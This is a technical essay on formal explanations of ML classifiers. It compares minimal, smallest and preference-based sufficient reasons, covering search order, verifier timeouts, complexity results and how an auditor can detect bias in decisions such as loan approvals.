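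| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

VeriX+ alone and the combined method are both designed to find minimal reasons, but the average length of their reasons differs for every network, so they must have returned different reasons for the same decision on at least some images. The combined method's reasons are shorter on average for three of the networks and longer for the fully connected traffic sign network.

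Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on a deeper network with residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME took about 32 minutes per image and dropped an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, so the reason contained more than half of the image. The paper reports only 241 dropped pixels for the full procedure, which is odd because the additional stage should only drop more.

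A third approach is to use a model that is easier to explain. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs. In their 2026 work on these models, Bassan and colleagues calculate how much each feature could lower the score and drop the features with the smallest effect first. Suppose the score is 10 above the threshold and four features could lower it by 1, 3, 5 and 8. Dropping the first three could lower the score by only 9, so the fourth feature is a reason by itself. In the reverse order, the algorithm drops the feature that could lower the score by 8, has to keep the next two, and then drops the last, which leaves a minimal reason with two features.

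For additive models, trying to remove features in order from least to most harmful always gives a smallest reason. Sorting the features also allows a binary search, so the number of calls to the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. On a credit dataset, this method took 133 seconds and returned 3.8 features on average. The deletion algorithm took 408 seconds to return about as many features when it tried them in order of sensitivity, and 474 seconds to return 12.4 when it tried them alphabetically. On a breast cancer dataset, ordering by sensitivity instead of alphabetically only reduced the deletion algorithm's result from 16.6 features to 16.3, while the smallest reason had 4.0. The guarantee of a smallest reason does not carry over to ordinary networks, where the damage from one feature depends on the others and finding a smallest reason is much harder.

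### When the verifier runs out of time

A verifier has a time limit for each query, which was 300 seconds in VeriX. If a query times out, the deletion algorithm keeps the feature being tested. The final set is still sufficient, because the algorithm drops a feature only when the verifier proves it can, but the set may no longer be minimal. Wu and colleagues measured a similar effect with a faster verifier that leaves hard queries unresolved, which increased the average reason for a digit from 181 to 331 pixels.

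A timeout can also change which reason the search returns. Checking the loan features in the order age, purpose, credit, bank normally gives {bank}. If the verifier runs out of time on credit, the algorithm keeps credit, then finds that it can drop bank, and returns {credit}. If the verifier runs out of time on age, the algorithm returns {age, bank}, and an overseer looking for age discrimination would have no way of knowing that age is superfluous.

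For large networks, every pixel in a reason can be there only because the verifier timed out. De Palma and colleagues put the limit for provably minimal reasons at networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. They also ran the standard search on networks with about 230,000 neurons, allowing 60 seconds per query. After several hours per image, the search had found no counterexamples, so the verifier had not shown that any pixel in those reasons was needed.

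The remedy is to report features separately when the verifier times out on them. In an example with nine features, the standard search drops the first five, finds a counterexample for the sixth, and times out on the seventh. It then drops the eighth, times out on the ninth, and returns the sixth, seventh and ninth without distinguishing them. The new method marks the seventh as "unknown" and lets it vary in later queries, which allows the verifier to find counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth. The new reason contains four features, three with counterexamples and one marked as unknown. This is more informative, but the eighth feature has changed from superfluous to important only because the method handles timeouts differently.

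### What the order means for an overseer

Research papers usually describe how they order the features, but the explanation itself is only a list of features. An applicant or auditor who receives {bank} cannot tell which order, sensitivity score or time limit produced it.

For some purposes, it does not matter which reason the search returns, because each one is a proven guarantee. Wu and colleagues, for example, applied VeriX to a network that uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway. An engineer may want to know whether the estimate stays within an acceptable error if certain pixels keep their values and the rest change slightly. The search finds a set of pixels for which this holds, whatever order it checks them in.

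The reply is much weaker when the overseer wants to know what the model relies on. Wu and colleagues suggest that VeriX could expose bias in a model that diagnoses skin diseases, because skin tone would appear in the explanation. Skin tone is certain to appear only if it is a necessary feature. If it belongs to some minimal reasons but not others, whether the overseer sees it depends on the search order.

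The simplest remedy is to publish the reason together with the order, the rule for ties, the verifier and the time limit. Anyone with access to the model could then repeat the search. A limit in seconds makes this harder, because a faster computer may settle a query within the limit when a slower one cannot. De Palma and colleagues mention limiting the number of case splits instead, which should make the result easier to reproduce.

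Someone can still try several orders and report the most convenient result, even if they publish the order they used. Fixing the order, or the rule that generates it, before any decisions are made prevents this. But a fixed order still systematically affects which features appear in explanations. If age always comes first, it will appear only in explanations of decisions for which it is necessary.

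The third remedy is to run the search several times in different orders. Ten random orders would miss {age, purpose} with a probability of 16%, and it takes seventeen to bring this below 5%. Starting each new run with features from the reasons already found is more efficient. After a first run finds {bank}, the order bank, age, purpose, credit gives {credit}, and the order bank, credit, age, purpose gives {age, purpose}, so three runs find all three reasons. For a network, each run requires a full search. Abstraction and refinement needed 2.8 hours per traffic sign, so ten runs would take more than a day. A few deliberately different orders are therefore more realistic than a large random sample.

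## Showing the smallest reason

An overseer can avoid most of the influence of the search order by asking for a smallest reason. The model, the decision and the permitted inputs determine which reasons are smallest, regardless of the order in which a tool tests the features. Ties are possible, but Audemard and colleagues usually found only a few in their decision trees.

### The case for brevity

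The usual argument for short reasons is that people find them easier to read. Ignatiev and colleagues assume this, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls it a well-established principle. Neither paper tests it on readers.

A shorter reason also covers more inputs. With *n* yes-or-no features, a reason with *k* features applies to 2^(*n*−*k*) possible inputs, so each feature fewer doubles that number. For the congressman's sixteen votes, a reason with nine votes covers 128 of the 65,536 possible voting records, and one with three votes covers 8,192. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four small neural networks on the same voting data and found reasons with only three to five votes for this congressman, where the classifier of Shih, Choi and Darwiche needed nine. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better. Another possibility is that the networks did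 not use most of his record.

A shorter reason can cover fewer real applicants than a longer one, even if it covers more possible inputs. For example, one applicant in a hundred might have the value fixed by a one-feature reason, while thirty in a hundred have both values fixed by a two-feature reason.

### The route that stays hidden

Bassan, Huang and Katz give the example of a model with three yes-or-no features, *f* = *x*₁ or (*x*₂ and *x*₃), and the input (1, 1, 1). The smallest reason for the output 1 is {*x*₁}, while {*x*₂, *x*₃} is minimal but not smallest.

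Someone who sees only {*x*₁} learns that *x*₁ was enough, but not that the model has a second, independent route to the decision and would have given the same output without *x*₁. Looking at more decisions may not help much. The model outputs 1 for five of the eight possible inputs. The smallest reason is {*x*₁} for four of them and shows the second route only for (0, 1, 1). If *x*₁ is a good credit score and *x*₂ is the applicant's sex, the smallest reason will never mention sex for anyone with a good score. If nearly everyone who qualifies by the second route also has a good score, an overseer could read thousands of smallest reasons without finding that route.

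The result also depends on how the lender divides the data into columns. If it stored *x*₂ and *x*₃ in a single column, each reason would have one feature, so neither would be shorter.

### Why smallest reasons are hard to find

Testing whether one set is sufficient is already difficult. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that this test is coNP-complete for neural networks with binary inputs. A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, which can be confirmed by running the network once. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every "yes". "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in coNP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. A method is fast if its running time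 grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Finding a smallest reason adds a second difficulty. One has to decide whether *there is* a set of at most *k* features such that *for all* values of the other features the decision stays the same. Problems of this "there is, for all" form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with the easily solved problems and adds one such alternation at each level. Barceló and colleagues proved that the smallest-reason problem for neural networks is complete for this level. Even with a verifier that answered every query instantly, one would still have to choose which sets to test. The deletion algorithm needs 784 queries to reduce a digit image to a minimal reason, but there are more than 10²² ways to choose ten of its pixels.

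The problem is easier for simpler models. For a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, the method is to rank the features by importance and check whether the top *k* are enough. For a decision tree, testing a set and finding a minimal reason are both fast, but finding a smallest reason is NP-complete. In an NP problem every "yes" answer has a short proof, while in a coNP problem every "no" answer does.

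In their 2025 paper on self-explaining networks, Bassan and colleagues extended the hardness result beyond binary inputs and proved that guaranteeing a reason within a factor of about √*n* of the smallest is equally hard. For scale, √784 is 28, though the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with *n*. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete even when a fixed baseline replaces the other features.

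Requiring only that the decision stay the same with a certain probability can shorten reasons, but it makes them harder to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example equivalent to a model that outputs 0 when exactly two of its three features are on, and 1 otherwise. The input being explained has all three on, and the required probability is 5/8. Dropping any one feature lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, so the deletion algorithm keeps all three. But the empty set meets the threshold, because the model outputs 1 for five of the eight inputs. Arenas and colleagues proved that with a probability threshold, even a minimal reason is hard to find for a decision tree.

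### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

These theorems compare the difficulty of problems but don't give the number of steps each one takes. To estimate running times, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables, where *c* is some constant above zero. 3-SAT is the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, with a computer-checked version.

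Lower bounds proved by assuming the hypothesis have lost their support, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). One of them was that finding *k* mutually connected points in a network of *n* points takes a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to *k*. Any claim that finding smallest reasons requires exponential time has also lost its support if it was proved that way. Such claims may still be true because, as Fortnow points out, a false premise can have true consequences.

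The completeness results of Barceló and colleagues and the results on near-smallest and probabilistic reasons still hold, because none of them depends on the hypothesis. They rule out fast methods only if P differs from NP, that is, if some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. That question remains open, as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) confirmed in December.

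A third group of results still holds, but an assumption used to interpret them now has less support. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations become easy to find when they are known to be short. Trying every set of *k* features out of *n* takes roughly *n*^*k* tests, which is manageable for two features but not for twenty. A better method would keep the power of *n* fixed however large *k* is. For several explanation problems, the researchers prove a form of hardness (W[1]- or W[2]-hardness) that makes such a method unlikely. The proofs do not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the hypothesis was one of the main reasons to believe that problems of this kind have no such method.

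None of this makes explanations easier to compute. The new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and closely related problems, and translating other problems into that form can add so many variables that the gain disappears. Fortnow also predicts, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

### How much shorter, and how much slower

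In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to find a smallest reason, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their search tests one candidate set of features at a time. If the set is not sufficient, the solver returns a counterexample. Any sufficient set must contain at least one of the features that the counterexample changed, so the next candidate is the smallest set that includes at least one feature from each list of changed features collected so far.

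For *f* at (1, 1, 1), the search first tries the empty set. Suppose the counterexample is (0, 0, 0), which changes all three features. The search might then try {*x*₂} and get (0, 1, 0), try {*x*₃} and get (0, 0, 1), and then try {*x*₁}, the only feature that all three counterexamples change. This set is sufficient, so the search stops without testing {*x*₂, *x*₃}. The method can take exponentially many rounds.

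The table gives average results per decision for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Minimal reason | Smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 features, 0.06 s | 9.4 features, 2.89 s |
| Heart disease | 13 | 8.6 features, 0.32 s | 7.9 features, 5.14 s |
| Congressional votes | 16 | 4.6 features, 0.13 s | 3.5 features, 0.25 s |
| Types of glass | 9 | 7.8 features, 0.15 s | 7.7 features, 0.29 s |

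On the nine datasets where both searches finished, minimal reasons contained 58% of the features on average and smallest reasons 53%, a difference of less than one feature per decision. The paper reports averages of 60.5% and 52.6%, but the first figure also includes three datasets on which the search for smallest reasons ran out of time. That search took between about two and 48 times as long as the search for minimal reasons, and for images of digits it found none within an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues called its overall advantage questionable.

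That conclusion is based on small tabular datasets and solvers from 2018. The gap in length can be much larger, as it was for the additive models of breast cancer data.

### Networks that learn to give short reasons

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to produce its own explanation. Besides the class, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network classifies each input a second time with the features outside the explanation altered. The training penalises wrong answers, answers that change on the second pass, and large explanations.

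They trained three image classifiers this way, then attacked them with an algorithm that searched for a different decision by changing each pixel outside the set by at most 0.12.

| Dataset | Average share of pixels in the set | Sets that survived the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.42% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 12.99% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
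| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

Generating the explanation takes a fraction of a millisecond, whereas search methods needed minutes per ImageNet photograph. But a set that survives an attack may still be insufficient, because the algorithm may have missed a counterexample. Nearly one in five ImageNet sets was definitely not sufficient. A heavier penalty on size gives smaller sets that fail more often.

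The tiny sets for digits, about 11 of 784 pixels, are also less impressive than they look, because the attack hardly changes the other pixels and the digit remains visible. When Bassan and colleagues trained a network to keep its answer with all the other pixels black, the average set grew to 24% of the image. Sets from the search tool Anchors preserved the answer 97.5% of the time under the mild attack, but only 16% of the time when the other pixels were black. On film reviews, where a mask token replaced the rest of the text, the sets contained 29% of the text and preserved the decision for 98% of reviews, while accuracy fell by 0.9%.

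An overseer can use this approach only if the developer adopts it before training, because it produces a new model and cannot explain an existing one. The size penalty may also affect which features the network relies on, and it can push a learned search towards a single answer when there are several.

### Confident on a twentieth of the image

Short reasons are not always readable. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for "sufficient input subsets", small sets of pixels that keep a classifier's confidence high when an average colour replaces everything else. Their search repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least, and keeps the pixels that last longest. It may not find the smallest possible set.

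On CIFAR-10, the networks were at least 99% confident when shown, on average, less than 5% of the image, or about 50 scattered pixels. Four people classifying these pixels were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see whole images. On ImageNet, a network needed 9% of the image to be 90% confident, and the pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were patches of sky. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence in pixels that people don't find meaningful.

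These sets may be artefacts of the method, since masked images are unlike the training data and the search picks the most favourable of a vast number of pixel subsets. Some of the patterns did come from the tool. For example, one network's pixels clustered along the bottom edge because of how the search broke ties.

Carter and colleagues answer that the patterns are real regularities in the data. They trained new networks on only the 5% of pixels kept from each image, then tested them on the pixels kept from unseen images. One design scored 92.5%, the same as with full images, while random selections of 5% gave 50%. I find this less convincing than it first appears, because the pixels were selected, in the test images too, to preserve the original network's prediction. Their positions may therefore reveal that prediction, and a new network could score well by learning to infer it from them.

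Their finding that misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones is harder to dismiss. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made those sets larger. The finding connects small sets to mistakes on ordinary, unmasked photographs.

### Useless to a reader, useful to an overseer

Someone who asks why a classifier labeled an image "panda" learns little from fifty scattered pixels. She can't compare them with anything she knows about pandas, and they may depend on the one network that produced them. When Carter and colleagues gave the pixels kept for one network to a second network of the same design, trained on the same data, the second network's accuracy was 26%, compared with 95% for the first. The smallest reason may also leave out a more sensible one. If a classifier has the same structure as *f*, where *x*₁ is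 the bamboo and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the animal's ears and eyes, the smallest reason includes the bamboo but not the animal.

For an overseer, the same pixels may be the most important thing to learn about the model. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that did well in tests but relied on the rulers that dermatologists place beside suspicious marks. A patient would learn nothing about her skin from a reason made of ruler pixels, but a hospital that saw it should stop using the classifier. A reason that showed the mark itself might also have been sufficient, but it would not have revealed the problem. Carter and colleagues therefore argue that a faithful method has to report meaningless patterns when the model relies on them.

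I think the overseer's case is stronger, provided she treats the smallest reason as a lead to investigate. If the bamboo is sufficient, the classifier may label a photograph of bamboo alone as a panda, and she can check for this error by testing it on such photographs. This doesn't mean the classifier would miss a panda in the snow, because the ears and eyes may also be sufficient.

She should also be wary of preferring models that give short reasons. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks, or randomly hiding a fifth of the pixels during training and use, made the sufficient sets larger. With hidden pixels, one network lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but gained 6 on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. Since longer reasons accompanied greater robustness, training a network to give the shortest possible reasons may make it less robust.

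## Showing the reason people find most plausible

An overseer could ask for the minimal reason that people find most convincing, instead of the smallest one. The smallest reason for the label "panda" may be a patch of bamboo, which few people would accept as an explanation. An explanation is **plausible** if it convinces people and **faithful** if it is true of the model, and it can be one without being the other. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on how language models explain their own answers, warns about convincing explanations that do not reflect what influenced the answer.

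Choosing an explanation because it is plausible normally risks choosing a false one. Minimal reasons seem to remove that risk, because every candidate is provably sufficient. The reasons {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose} are all true of the lender's model, so it seems harmless to show an overseer the one she finds most natural.

### How people choose causes

People rarely give the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation and describes how people choose. For example, they tend to pick abnormal causes. The Challenger explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every shuttle launch.

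People also tend to prefer necessary causes. Suppose a beetle carries two mutations, and either one makes its wings grow longer at certain temperatures. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that temperature is a better explanation than either mutation, since the wings would still have grown longer with only one of the mutations. In the terms used here, the longer wings have two minimal reasons, each consisting of the temperature and one mutation, and temperature is the only necessary feature.

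The loan approval has no necessary feature, so this preference cannot determine which reason to show. Chockler and Halpern define a finer measure, the degree of responsibility, which equals 1/(*N* + 1) for each cause, where *N* is the number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause alone. Miller reports an experiment in which this measure was better than two simpler models at predicting how people divide responsibility within a team. But all four loan features have the same degree of responsibility, 1/3. Age, for example, becomes decisive only after the credit score and the bank balance have both fallen, so *N* is 2.

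Two other criteria in Miller's review are simplicity and agreement with what people already believe. Simplicity favours {credit} and {bank} over {age, purpose}, and prior beliefs can then be used to choose between {credit} and {bank}. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found such beliefs in written comments on explanations of loan decisions. Some participants confidently named income or employment as the critical factor, and one wrote about unemployment, "There is no other reason that matters."

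The choice also depends on who is asked. Kahneman and Tversky described a fatal car crash and asked people to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People who imagined themselves in the victim's family tended to change something the victim had done, such as taking an unusual route home, while those who imagined themselves in the other driver's family more often changed something that driver had done.

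### Turning preferences into a search

A tool needs a formal description of its user's preferences to compute a plausible reason. Audemard's group, which had earlier counted the reasons in decision trees, proposed four such descriptions in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022).

The simplest way to specify which reasons are preferred is to list the features that may appear. If the overseer leaves age off the list, only the reasons {credit} and {bank} remain. A second option is a logical condition that every reason must satisfy, for instance to comply with a regulation. The third is to rank features from least to most expected, and the deletion algorithm then tries to drop the least expected ones first. The fourth is to give each feature a penalty and prefer the reason with the lowest total.

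In the loan example, suppose an overseer expects the credit score to matter most and age least. She assigns a penalty of 1 to credit, 2 to bank, 3 to purpose and 4 to age. The total penalty is then 1 for {credit}, 2 for {bank} and 7 for {age, purpose}, so the tool shows her {credit}. If every feature had a penalty of 1, the preferred reasons would be the ones with the fewest features.

Small changes in the arithmetic can reverse the result. *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees* (Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, 2023) scores features for usefulness and picks the reason with the highest total. The same overseer could score credit 9, bank 8, purpose 7 and age 6. {age, purpose} now wins with 13, against 9 for {credit}, even though she ranked age last. Each added feature raises the total, which favours long reasons here but counts against them when the numbers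 are penalties to be minimised.

The same problem affects the 2022 paper. In some of its experiments, Audemard and colleagues reversed the sign of importance scores to get costs, then added a constant to make every cost positive, as their solver requires. This can change which reason is preferred when the competing reasons have different numbers of features, although they state that it does not. With costs of −9, −8, −7 and −6 for credit, bank, purpose and age, the preferred reason is {age, purpose}, which has the lowest total, −13. Adding 10 to each cost gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the preferred reason becomes {credit}.

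Users of the PyXAI library can already express such preferences by giving each feature a penalty or listing features to exclude (PyXAI, *Preferences*). *Pareto-Optimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Bounia, 2026) combines preferences with reasons that only have to hold with high probability. One of its algorithms lists the best available trade-offs between a reason's length, its error rate and the user's preferences, so that the user can choose among them.

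### How much the preferences matter

Audemard and colleagues tested costs on random forests, in which many decision trees vote on each decision. They used reasons that fix the votes of more than half the trees. These are easier to compute than minimal reasons but can contain superfluous features. They had no data on users' preferences, so they derived costs from SHAP scores, from the forest's own measure of feature importance, and from how common the words in each feature's name are.

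For predictions of heart disease, an average decision had 41.7 smallest reasons of this kind but only 1.3 or 1.4 preferred ones, depending on the costs. For a dataset on student placements, the number fell from 50.7 to between 1.2 and 1.4. Having so few preferred reasons makes it practical to show them all, but it is weak evidence that the tool has found the reasons people want. Detailed costs rarely produce ties, so almost any set of costs will leave only a few preferred reasons. Bounia and colleagues included random weights in their study of decision trees on 18 datasets, and reported that the number of preferred reasons was much smaller whatever the weights.

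They also asked whether different preferences lead to different reasons. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone over 50 with a low income, an unpaid earlier loan and no permanent contract. There are three minimal reasons, and each combines the unpaid loan with two of the other three features. One banker wants to avoid age because the client cannot change it, so her weights select the reason that combines contract, income and unpaid loan. Another thinks age matters alongside the unpaid loan, and this preference selects the two reasons that include age. Both bankers see the unpaid loan, which is necessary, but whether they see age depends on their preferences.

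To measure such differences, Bounia and colleagues counted the features that appear in one reason but not the other. The distance between two sets of preferred reasons is the smallest count between any reason in one set and any reason in the other. For the two bankers, it is 2. Average distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.5 on the COMPAS data about reoffending, and from 0 to 0.23 on the placement data. Bounia and colleagues concluded that different weights lead to similar explanations.

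Two different minimal reasons always differ in at least two features, because each has one that the other lacks. An average distance of 0.5 therefore means that the two sets had no reason in common for at most a quarter of the decisions. However, random weights produced about as much agreement. On COMPAS, SHAP's reasons were 0.32 away from both those selected by the explanation tool Anchors and those selected by random weights between 1 and 10. The closeness may therefore come from the trees and from the way the distance takes the best-matching pair. It does not show that people with different expectations would see the same explanation.

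### Finding what one expected

The case for plausible reasons assumes that choosing among true explanations is harmless. In the earlier example, the overseer expects lenders to rely on credit scores and ranks {credit} as the most plausible reason. {credit} is a minimal reason for every approved applicant with a score above 700, so the tool shows it to the overseer whether or not the applicant would also have qualified through age and purpose.

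Suppose the lender instead had a model that approves everyone with a score above 700 and nobody else. The tool would again show {credit} for all the same applicants, so the overseer could not tell the model with an age rule from the one without, however many of these explanations she read. With her own costs, the tool never shows {age, purpose} for an applicant who qualifies in all three ways. With a random search order, it would have a one in six chance of showing {age, purpose} for each such applicant, so a long series of explanations without age would be some evidence against an age rule.

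As with smallest reasons, a hidden route becomes visible only in decisions where the favoured routes are missing. But smallest reasons hide routes because of their length, regardless of the overseer, while this method hides the routes she would have found surprising. This happens even if she chose the costs honestly, though a lender could also choose them to hide something.

Each explanation the overseer reads is still faithful, but a plausible one makes it tempting to conclude that the model uses nothing else. Miller describes a study by Preston and Epley in which people who had listed observations that a belief could explain rated the belief as more probable than people who had not. For the same reason, an overseer who keeps seeing her theory of lending explain approvals may also become more confident in it.

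### What convincing explanations do

Recent experiments on language models give indirect evidence about this danger. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, but they knew enough to follow an explanation. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

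| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to plausibility. Participants rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the answer existed, and the lowest to the text that the answering model had produced while working on the problem. Palod and colleagues stress that this text may not be fully faithful either, but it at least comes from the model that gave the answer.

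The evidence that convincing explanations lead people to accept wrong answers is weaker. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the increase in acceptance from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of correct answers by much more, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that such arguments persuade without informing. The result for showing both sides is more encouraging, because that group accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the group without explanations, but it also needs a larger study.

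Other experiments also had mixed results. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles with help from a language model, and the model's explanations increased their confidence even when its label differed from the reference label. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested whether explanations with conflicting parts strengthen people's existing beliefs. Participants mostly kept their first judgement whatever they saw. They found the conflicting explanations useful, although these did not improve accuracy, and there was no strong evidence that they reinforced confirmation bias more than other explanations did.

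These experiments support the view that finding an explanation helpful is a poor test of its faithfulness, but none of them asked people to choose among several proven reasons for one decision. The argument about {credit} follows from how the tool selects reasons, so it does not depend on these experiments.

### When a strange reason is an artefact

Human judgement is more useful when the candidate explanations have passed a weaker test than a proof. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes a model that scores what a beer review says about taste. The model assigns each word of praise or criticism to the nearest word for an aspect of the beer, such as taste or smell. The review reads "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing."

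If we test sets of words by blanking out the rest, two minimal sets preserve the score: "Tastes" with the first "amazing", and "Tastes" with the second. The second set is an artefact of the blanking. In the full review, the model assigns the second "amazing" to smell, but when "smell" is blanked out, "Tastes" becomes the nearest aspect and the model counts the praise towards taste instead. Someone who knows English would probably notice that the second set looks wrong.

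A stricter test would also catch it. Keeping "smell" and blanking out only the first "amazing" leaves no praise for taste and changes the score. The second set is therefore not sufficient when each of the other words may be present or blank. Judgement is most useful for tools that fill in the rest of the input in only one way, as most image tools do.

Judging explanations by their plausibility doesn't reveal every problem with tests that look for a minimal set of words. Another of Camburu's models adds up the scores for all aspects of a beer. It gives the highest score to a review that calls the appearance amazing, the smell good and the taste bad. The good smell and bad taste cancel out, so the minimal set contains only "amazing" and "appearance". This explanation looks sensible, but it omits the smell and taste, which the model also took into account.

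A strange reason also does not have to be an artefact. When ResNet50 labelled the tennis player's shorts "racket", the reason looked wrong because the network had made a mistake. An overseer should therefore test an implausible reason again, perhaps with a different replacement for the missing parts, and discard it only if it fails that test, since it may be evidence she needs of a model's mistake.

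### Putting the surprising reason first

A supporter of showing people the reasons they prefer can reply that these need not be the reasons they expect. *Selective Explanations* (Lai and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing which reasons to show according to the task. Someone looking for errors in a model could name the features it should not use and see those first. An auditor looking for bias could ask to see protected features first, along with features that may stand in for them, such as a postcode.

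This answers the objection well, but giving age a low cost is not enough. Suppose age has a cost of 1 and the other three loan features have a cost of 5 each. {credit} and {bank} then have a cost of 5 each, while {age, purpose} has a cost of 6 and stays hidden because of purpose. The auditor would have to lower the cost of purpose too, but she has no grounds for doing that until she has seen {age, purpose}. It is safer to rank whole reasons, showing any that contains age before any that does not.

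Audemard and colleagues recommend the opposite for protected features, leaving them out of explanations whenever possible. They argue that if every possible reason includes the feature, the decision is biased, and the explanation will show it. That works when the protected feature is necessary. In the loan approval, age is relevant but not necessary, so their rule would hide it from an auditor who wanted to know whether the model ever uses it.

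Showing sensitive reasons first can also mislead an auditor. If she saw {age, purpose}, she might think the applicant's age decided the outcome, even though the applicant would have received the loan at 18. She can also ask only for features she already suspects, so she would not have thought to list the pixels of a tennis player's shorts as sensitive.

Lai and colleagues suggest a way to show people the reasons they prefer while hiding less of the rest. In their study of film reviews, a small model learns which words a person considers relevant, and the display greys out the other words in the explanation instead of removing them. For the loan, a similar display could show {credit} prominently and {age, purpose} in grey beneath it. The overseer would still get the explanation she finds natural, but would also see that the model has an age rule.

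## What an auditor can conclude from one reason

An auditor who receives only the minimal reason {credit} learns that the model approves every applicant whose score is exactly 750. Darwiche and Hirth (2022) point out in *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* that two decisions that share a reason must have the same outcome, so she can check this against the lender's records without access to the model. If the lender refused anyone with a score of 750, {credit} is not sufficient.

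The auditor learns much less about the rest of the application. She cannot tell from {credit} whether the applicant needed that credit score or whether the bank balance also contributed, and a feature in the reason need not matter more than one outside it. Darwiche and Hirth prove exactly what the presence or absence of a feature in a reason shows about discrimination.

### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

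A **protected feature** is one that decisions are not supposed to depend on, such as race or age. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision **biased** if changing only protected features could alter it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. The bias can help or harm an applicant. A biased decision in this sense is not always unfair or illegal. For example, a lender may have to turn away people who are too young to sign a contract.

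Their first theorem is that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its minimal reasons contains a protected feature. If some minimal reason contains none, changing only protected features leaves that reason in place, so the decision stays the same. If every minimal reason contains one, the set of all unprotected features cannot be sufficient, because every sufficient set contains a minimal reason. Some input that differs only in protected features therefore gets a different decision.

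The second theorem is that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a minimal reason that contains a protected feature. If the classifier is biased, such a reason exists by the first theorem. Conversely, if a minimal reason contains age, the rest of the reason is not sufficient on its own, so there is a second applicant who shares the rest and gets a different decision. If we give her the first applicant's age, she matches the whole reason, and her decision changes to the first applicant's. We changed only her age, so her original decision was biased.

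With age as the protected feature, the approval of the original loan applicant is unbiased, because the reason {credit} does not contain age. The lender's model is biased, because the reason {age, purpose} contains age. An auditor who sees only {credit} can rightly conclude that this decision is unbiased, but she misses that the model uses age. If she sees only {age, purpose}, she can rightly conclude that the model uses age, but she may wrongly think that this approval depended on it.

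The second proof also shows how to find an applicant whose outcome does depend on age. Purpose alone does not guarantee approval, since the model refuses an 18-year-old who wants an education loan and has a score of 600 and a balance of 10,000. If she were 30, the model would approve her. The 30-year-old's only minimal reason for approval is {age, purpose}, and the 18-year-old's only minimal reason for refusal is {age, credit, bank}, so both decisions are biased.

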